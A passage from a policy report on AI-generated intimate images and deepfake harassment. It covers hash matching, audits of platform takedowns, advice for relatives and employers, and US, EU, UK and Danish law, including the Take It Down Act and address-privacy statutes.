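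Hash matching works well when somebody keeps reposting the same file. It is much less useful when the attacker can generate a new one, because the hash describes the picture and not the person in it. If a new fake shows the same woman in another pose, its hash will probably differ from the first one in far more than 31 places.

Suppose an attacker makes ten fakes from one photograph and posts each on five sites. If the woman finds one fake, reports it and submits its hash, and all five sites take part, she can get all five copies of that fake removed. The other 45 posts stay up. She could also hash the original photograph, which might match a fake that changed only a small part of it. But the hash would also match the harmless original, which she or her family may have posted.

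A bystander may be unable to take the first step, hashing the image, because they don't know it exists or have only heard about it and don't have the file. If a colleague tells a target's father about a fabricated video, the father would have to ask for a copy to hash it, and someone trying to help him would have to send the video again.

Platforms could solve much of this problem because they already hold the reported file. In a public comment to the Board, Stacey Kelly-Maher proposed that platforms add an image to a shared database, such as StopNCII's, once reviewers confirm that it is abusive. A friend's report on Instagram could then help block copies on other participating sites, even if the woman never learned about the video. Meta would still have to act on the friend's report first, so hash matching cannot fully replace third-party reporting.

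Hash matching also works only where a participating company can examine what people send, so submitting a hash to every participating social network would not stop someone from texting the image to the victim's mother. Many synthetic intimate images circulate in private groups and disappearing messages, which Indicator notes the victim cannot see.

### Do platforms act on the reports they accept?

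Even the depicted person's own report may never reach a human reviewer. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* describes a fake Facebook video of a Scottish councillor making an offensive statement about refugees and rape. She and another user reported the video for bullying, and both appealed, but no human reviewed the reports or the appeals. The post containing the video received more than 5,000 views. The councillor was a public figure complaining about a non-sexual video, so the case does not show how Meta handles intimate images.

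The best test of removals is *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, but removed none in the non-consensual nudity group in more than three weeks.

In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), the researchers filed reports to X while posing as the women in the images, who did not exist. The 25 nudity reports therefore appeared to come from the person depicted, but they still failed. With so few reports, X's true removal rate for nudity reports could have been as high as about 14%, which would still be far below the rate for copyright reports.

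Copyright complaints are a poor fallback for bystanders who want an image removed. Copyright usually belongs to whoever took the original photograph, so a target's mother may have no claim if the attacker copied her picture from an employer's website. A copyright notice also includes the sender's contact details, which the platform may pass on to the person who posted the image. If that person is a stalker, the complaint could reveal the sender's address to him.

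Qiwei, the lead researcher, concludes from the audit that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies. The 48-hour removal duty that began in May 2026 should therefore help, especially as the civil penalty can reach $53,088 for each violation. In its document *US Take It Down Act*, X now promises to remove intimate images, including synthetic ones, within 48 hours of a valid report. People in the US can file a report without an account, which would remove one obstacle for someone like the woman in the Instagram case.

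Nobody seems to have published an independent test of removals since the duty began. Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May and found some way to report synthetic intimate images on all except Apple's App Store. Bluesky appeared to require an account to file a report, and Indicator found no option specifically for deepfakes on Snapchat. These checks do not show whether platforms act on the reports.

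The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, sent warning letters to a dozen companies on 20 May, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary. In the FTC's template for such letters, staff say they had reason to believe that the platform had not complied, which is not a formal finding. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to include these removal requests in their transparency reports. Useful figures would include how many requests each company received and rejected, and how long removal took.

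Researchers could also repeat the 2024 audit with one group of reports from the apparent victim and another from a friend. That would measure how much protection a person loses when she does not know about the image.

Even if platforms removed material quickly, people would still have to do much of the work of reporting it. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 victims, who described reporting systems as hostile, opaque and ineffective. The forms often reduced a complicated experience to a few narrow options. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but the limited options matter particularly when the abuse extends to a family. A form that asks about one image has no obvious place to explain that the same man has also written to the victim's employer and threatened her mother.

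Experts told the Board that good systems let people report several posts at once. For a family, that could mean one case file that relatives can add to, so a reviewer sees the whole campaign. Each adult would still need to control what happens to images of themselves.

### When a parent, school or employer receives the material

Recipients are often the first to find out, and sometimes the only ones. How they respond can affect whether the police identify the sender. Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Traces of Abuse* that synthetic images usually contain fewer clues about their maker than real ones. An ex-partner's secret recording might show his flat or his tattoo, but a fake made from a public photograph could have come from almost anyone. When someone sends unsolicited sexual images, the most useful traces are usually in how they sent them.

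A recipient should keep the original message, with the sender's number or address and the time it arrived, before blocking anyone. A screenshot of the image alone may leave out the most useful information. The recipient should act quickly if messages are set to disappear, and an employer should ask its IT staff to preserve the email records. The recipient should not forward the image to colleagues for their opinion. If it may show a child, they should contact the police promptly and not make further copies.

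Recipients may also have grounds to report the sender for harassing them. Meta bans sexually harassing contact. To judge whether contact was unwanted, it considers whether the recipient reported it, objected or blocked the sender. A co-worker who received a fabricated video could report the sender under this rule, even though Meta might not accept the co-worker's word that the woman in the video had not consented.

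Somebody usually has to tell the depicted person, because she may be the only one who can get the image removed elsewhere. It is generally safest to speak to her privately and describe the message, without showing her the picture unless she asks. Telling her family first can be dangerous. The Digital Rights Foundation, which runs a helpline in Pakistan, told the Board about Pakistani women in Italy and the UK who were victims of AI-generated image abuse and later of honour killings. A relative who receives such an image may help the depicted woman or endanger her, and she is more likely than her employer to know which.

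Middle and high schools in the US can join an Instagram partnership programme in which Meta prioritises their reports and tells them the outcome. But if a rule requires self-reporting, the target still has to make the report. A school can therefore get a fake nude of a pupil reviewed faster, since such images are banned whoever reports them, but may be unable to report a humiliating video on behalf of a teacher whose face appears in it.

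An employer can limit the damage at work by blocking the sender, asking staff not to share the material, and assuring the employee that it will not treat the material as evidence of misconduct. A manager who starts by asking the employee whether the material is real gives the attacker part of what he wanted.

Most official advice is for the person in the image. The Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), which carries the agency's September guidance, explains that victims can report an image to the platform and complain to the FTC if it is still up after 48 hours. It also links to StopNCII's list of support organisations. A parent or manager can pass this on, but it offers them little help with a message they have received themselves.

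Help can also be hard to find. A student review cited by Indicator found that advertisements for paid removal services can push platforms' free reporting forms down the search results. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* recommends that platforms direct people to helplines and legal aid as soon as they submit a report. Platforms could do the same for anyone who reports an unwanted sexual image in a private message, since that person may be a frightened parent who doesn't know the picture is fake.

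## Does the law protect the people around a target?

Laws on synthetic intimate images usually protect the person in the picture, while stalking laws protect the person the attacker wants to frighten and sometimes her close family. Someone close to the target may therefore count as a victim under one law but not the other, and often neither protects a friend or colleague.

### The Take It Down Act

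U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" a digital forgery of an adult online without that person's consent. A digital forgery is an intimate image that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. The Act covers any "identifiable individual", meaning anyone whose face, likeness or other recognisable feature appears in the image. The person need not be famous, so the definition includes the father in the Ohio video.

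The Act also seems to cover attackers who use one person's picture to hurt another. Prosecutors must show either that publication harmed the person depicted or that the attacker intended it "to cause harm", and the Act does not specify to whom. On this reading, a man who fabricates a video of a father to humiliate the daughter would commit the offence even if the father never learned of it. Courts could still read the Act more narrowly.

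Threatening to publish a forgery is a separate offence if the purpose is intimidation, coercion, extortion or mental distress. The threat doesn't have to be addressed to the person depicted, so the offence covers a man who threatens a mother with fake images of her daughter. The maximum sentence is 18 months if the daughter is an adult, compared with two years for publishing the images. A threat to injure the mother or reveal her address would have to fall under another law.

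A co-worker who receives a fabricated video is not a victim under the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Congress defined neither "knowingly" nor "publish", so it is unclear whether sending the video privately to a few colleagues counts as publishing it. Strahler's guilty plea does not settle this, because he both sent material to people and posted it on the web. Under the Act, recipients may legally share the image in good faith with the police, or to get help after receiving it unsolicited, or to assist the person it depicts.

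The 48-hour removal duty also depends on a request from the person depicted or an authorised representative, and the Act does not explain how someone becomes authorised. If a video shows several people, each can make a request. The Ohio woman could therefore have asked a platform to remove the video of herself and her father without involving him, but she would have needed his authority if it had shown only him. The duty does not apply to email.

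Victims may also find it hard to sue the attacker for compensation. The Act gives them no express right to sue, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over real intimate images, but whether it covers fakes is unsettled.

### The federal stalking statute

The Take It Down Act does not cover non-sexual fakes, such as a staged kidnapping photograph. The federal stalking statute could, because it does not depend on images. According to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the statute applies to someone who repeatedly uses the mail, the internet or another communication service with intent to harass, intimidate or injure "another person".

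Prosecutors must also show that the conduct made that person reasonably fear death or serious injury, either to herself or to an immediate family member, spouse or intimate partner, or that it caused any of these people substantial emotional distress or was reasonably likely to. A relative's distress therefore counts even if the attacker only wants to hurt the primary target. A cloned voice begging for help could qualify, as could a message naming a child's school.

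The statute takes its definition of immediate family from another federal law, reproduced on the legal reference site Justia. It covers a spouse, parent, sibling or child, someone the person is raising as a parent would, and any other relative by blood or marriage who lives in the same household. Friends, flatmates and colleagues are outside the definition, as is a grandmother who lives elsewhere, although the statute has counted fear for the target's dog or horse since 2018.

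A friend can be a victim in her own right if the attacker means to harass her too, because "another person" can be anyone. That intent is harder to prove, since a stalker who publishes a friend's address may claim he only wanted to find the primary target. A single email to a colleague is also not enough, because the offence requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two connected acts. If a man sends twenty of a woman's colleagues one fabricated video each, he may not have stalked any of them, but all twenty messages would be evidence that he stalked her.

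### Laws that hide home addresses

In 2020 a lawyer found a federal judge's address online, went to her home in New Jersey, killed her son and wounded her husband. In 2022 Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act, named after the son. The federal judiciary said on the U.S. Courts website that the act would help protect judges and their families "where they are most vulnerable, at home".

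A judge can send a website or business a written request to remove personal contact and location details for herself and her immediate family. The recipient has 72 hours to comply, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Protecting Covered Information in Public Records*. Data brokers may not knowingly buy or sell this information. Exceptions cover news and commentary, details the judge has chosen to publish, and information lawfully obtained from the federal government.

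Under this law, the request has to come from the judge or her agent, so her relatives cannot make it themselves. If a business refuses, the courts' administrative office can seek an injunction through the Justice Department, but the family can recover damages only if the business then knowingly violates the court's order.

More than a dozen states have similar laws. New Jersey's covers police officers, judges, prosecutors and their immediate families, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026). Like public-figure lists, these laws don't protect a stalking victim with an ordinary job, or her family. Some judges are also left out, including immigration and Social Security judges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Left-Out Judges Eye Protections Two Years After New Security Law* (2024).

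| Bystander | Take It Down Act | Federal stalking statute | Address laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father in a fabricated sexual video | Victim; can request removal himself | His distress counts if the attacker means to harass his daughter | Only if a close relative, or he himself, holds a protected job |
| Mother threatened with fakes of her daughter | Threat is a crime; she needs her daughter's authority to request removal | Her fear and distress count | Same |
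| Co-worker who is sent a video | Not a victim, but may lawfully report it | Only if the attacker repeatedly harasses the co-worker too | Same |
| Friend whose address is published | Nothing | Only if the attacker repeatedly harasses the friend too | Same |

The address laws also face free-speech challenges. Smalley (2026) reports in *Court strikes down West Virginia law* that a federal appeals court struck down that state's version on 27 October 2026. The judges found that it restricted speech based on its subject and made data brokers liable in too many circumstances. Unlike similar laws elsewhere, the West Virginia law let officials sue without first asking a company to remove their details.

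New Jersey's Daniel's Law may be struck down next. On 12 August the state's Supreme Court held that someone seeking actual damages under the law need not prove anything about the company's state of mind, according to Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel's Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026). A federal appeals court still has to decide whether the law is constitutional, and Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* reports that First Amendment experts think the law probably won't survive after the state ruling. The Anderl Act looks safer because it requires a written request and exempts speech on matters of public concern.

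Press-freedom groups object to restrictions on sharing officials' home addresses because reporters and protesters sometimes need them. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press writes that courts have often struck down such restrictions when they burdened watchdog reporting or lawful protest. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, replied in a brief on the New Jersey case that not every data protection law violates the First Amendment.

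The objection is much weaker for a private individual. A journalist might need to check whether a judge lives in her district, but will seldom have a reason to publish the address of a stalking victim's friend. Current US law therefore gives special protection to the addresses with the most news value and little to those with the least. A Senate bill, S. 2850, would extend the federal protection to legislators and survivors of abuse, according to the as-introduced text on Congress.wiki. The survivors would qualify because of the danger they face rather than their jobs.

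### Rules in the EU, the UK and Denmark

The EU's ban on AI undressing tools has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (wording quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban covers audio as well as pictures. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

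The EU's ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent gives a target's mother the same protection as a celebrity, and it applies when someone generates the image, even if nobody publishes it. The ban also covers apps that weren't designed for undressing people, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company may still sell a general image generator if it has adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) says these could include safe prompt design or abuse detection. It is not yet clear which safeguards count as adequate. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

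The ban may be less effective against the harasser himself. The European Parliament's *AI Act* says the ban also applies to "deployers" who use a system for this purpose. But the January 2026 version of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, exempts individuals from their obligations when they use AI for "a purely personal non-professional activity". A man making fakes of his ex-wife's sister at home might try to rely on that exemption, although national criminal law could still apply to him.

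Since January 2024, the Sexual Offences Act 2003 has made it a crime in England and Wales to share, or threaten to share, an image that appears to show someone in an intimate state. A threat can qualify if the attacker wants either the person depicted or "another person who knows" that person to fear he will carry it out. That other person need not be a relative, so the law would protect a friend or employer as well as a mother.

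The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offences took effect in February 2026. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone else saw the image, so the law can reach an attacker who keeps fakes of a target's adult relatives on his phone, but the police still have to find them. In December 2025 the government announced plans to outlaw making and supplying tools that digitally undress people.

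None of these image rules covers a fabricated confession or a fake kidnapping photograph. Denmark's government proposed a broader right in 2025. Its bill to amend the Copyright Act would let anyone object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice, with an exception for satire and parody. The imitation need not be sexual, so a target's brother could demand the removal of a fake video of him admitting to theft. However, the right applies to material made available to the public, so it might not help if the attacker sent the video only to the brother's parents.

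The EU also has a rule that covers non-sexual fakes. Providers of generative AI must mark their output in a machine-readable format, and Jarovsky notes that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. A parent with the right software could perhaps use the mark to tell that a photograph is fake, but only if the attacker used a compliant tool and the mark survived.

### Protection orders and data deletion

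A protection order is a court order that forbids a particular person to contact, threaten or approach someone. Where local law allows, a judge can use it to protect people outside the immediate family, such as a new partner, flatmate or colleague, by naming them as well as the primary target. The order in the Ohio case did not do this.

Federal law makes it a crime to cross a state line intending to violate a protection order's protection of "another person". That phrase is not limited to the person who applied for the order, so the offence can cover other people the order protects. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. Because the offence requires travel, it does not apply to someone who harasses people from home, but the state that issued the order can normally punish that person for violating it.

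If an order names people, the stalker learns whom the primary target cares about. A judge could reduce this risk by describing a group, such as "anyone employed at her workplace", or by banning the stalker from sending anyone images of her. A ban on conduct would also protect people nobody had thought to name. But an order requires a known attacker, and many stalkers ignore orders.

People can use deletion rights before anyone has identified an attacker. California's Delete Act of 2023 lets any resident send one request to every registered data broker through a state website, and brokers had to begin processing these requests in August 2026. Residents do not have to hold public office or show that they are in danger. The right does not cover information that brokers take from public records, so it is less effective against people-search sites. New Jersey's data broker law took effect in June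 2026, but regulators have postponed registration until spring, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

Individual deletion also leaves relatives' records in place. If a woman removes her record, her mother's may still list her as a daughter and give their shared address. Each adult has to make a separate request, and a relative who feels safe may not bother. Lawmakers could combine California's open eligibility with the Anderl Act's family request, so that one person could ask brokers to hide a whole household. Brokers would need the relatives' names and would have to keep that list secure, as the Anderl Act already requires of online services. A mistaken or malicious request would do limited harm, because it would only make somebody harder to find.

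### Have new rules reduced the abuse?

The best study so far, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025), followed three websites from November 2024 to September 2025. It found more activity after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepFakes closed a week later.

They used a method called synthetic control, because a before-and-after comparison would not account for growth that might have happened anyway. For each section devoted to synthetic intimate images, they weighted the same site's other pornographic sections so that their combined activity followed a similar path before the change. They used this weighted mix to estimate what would have happened without the change. The estimated effect was the gap between that estimate and the actual figures.

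| Section | Extra posts per week | Rank among sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| AI and fakes section, first site | 737 | 1st of 27 |
| AI-generated category, second site | 103 | 1st of 51 |
| Request board, third site | 3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The last column shows the results of a check against chance. The researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, treating it as the affected one. On all three sites, the AI section departed furthest from its estimate. The result for the request board is statistically weak because there were only ten sections to compare, so it would have come first by luck one time in ten. Two other categories on the second site, for fakes and celebrities, showed no significant change.

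The request board matters most for bystanders. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86.1% asked for synthetic intimate images. Users often described the women they wanted depicted as wives, girlfriends, co-workers or classmates. Most of the women seemed to be private individuals.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved to other sites and that the rules did not suppress the activity. The increase is well supported, but its cause is less certain. On the first site, activity began to rise in mid-March, before the House vote and around the time of a UK compliance deadline. Better image generators could also have increased posting in the AI sections without affecting ordinary pornography, and that growth would appear in the comparison as an effect of the new rules. The researchers did not measure every site that users might have joined or left, so the trend in total activity could differ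 from the one they found.

The study also does not test the removal duty, which began in May 2026, eight months after the data end. When the data end, the criminal offence had existed for only about four months and nobody had been convicted under it. After Strahler's guilty plea, the Act's House sponsor, Rep. María Elvira Salazar, said "This conviction proves the TAKE IT DOWN Act is working" in her office's *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). One conviction proves that prosecutors can use the Act, but not that it has deterred other people.

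The removal duty may work unevenly, because the sites have handled removal requests differently. As far as the researchers could tell, the first site honoured no requests, and its infrastructure was linked to Belize. The second generally seemed to comply. The third explained how to file a request, but its posts disappeared within days, often too soon for a request to matter, and other users could have saved the images by then.

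### Free-expression objections to removal duties

In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) accepts that non-consensual intimate images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The removal section gives critics some grounds for concern. The criminal offence excludes images that are "a matter of public concern", but the removal duty does not. A politician could therefore demand the removal of a genuine photograph that exposed misconduct. The section also gives the person who posted an image no right to respond and sets no specific penalty for a false request. Pfefferkorn described pressure on platforms to remove whatever people report, and these gaps add to it.

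Supporters can reply that the duty covers only intimate images, and that such images of private individuals rarely contribute to public debate. A platform can also restore a picture it removed by mistake, but it cannot retrieve copies of a fabricated video that a woman's colleagues have already saved. This is a good argument for fast removal, but not for omitting safeguards. Congress could add an exception for matters of public concern, a right to appeal after removal and a penalty for knowingly false requests without making genuine victims wait longer.

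The objections become stronger if lawmakers extend the 48-hour duty to non-sexual fakes. A moderator can usually see whether a picture is intimate, but not whether a video of a man admitting to theft is fabricated, satirical or true. If platforms had to remove such videos on request, the man could use the law to hide a real confession. Letting a court decide on the evidence and act against the person who made the fake would be safer, though the target's family would wait longer for help.
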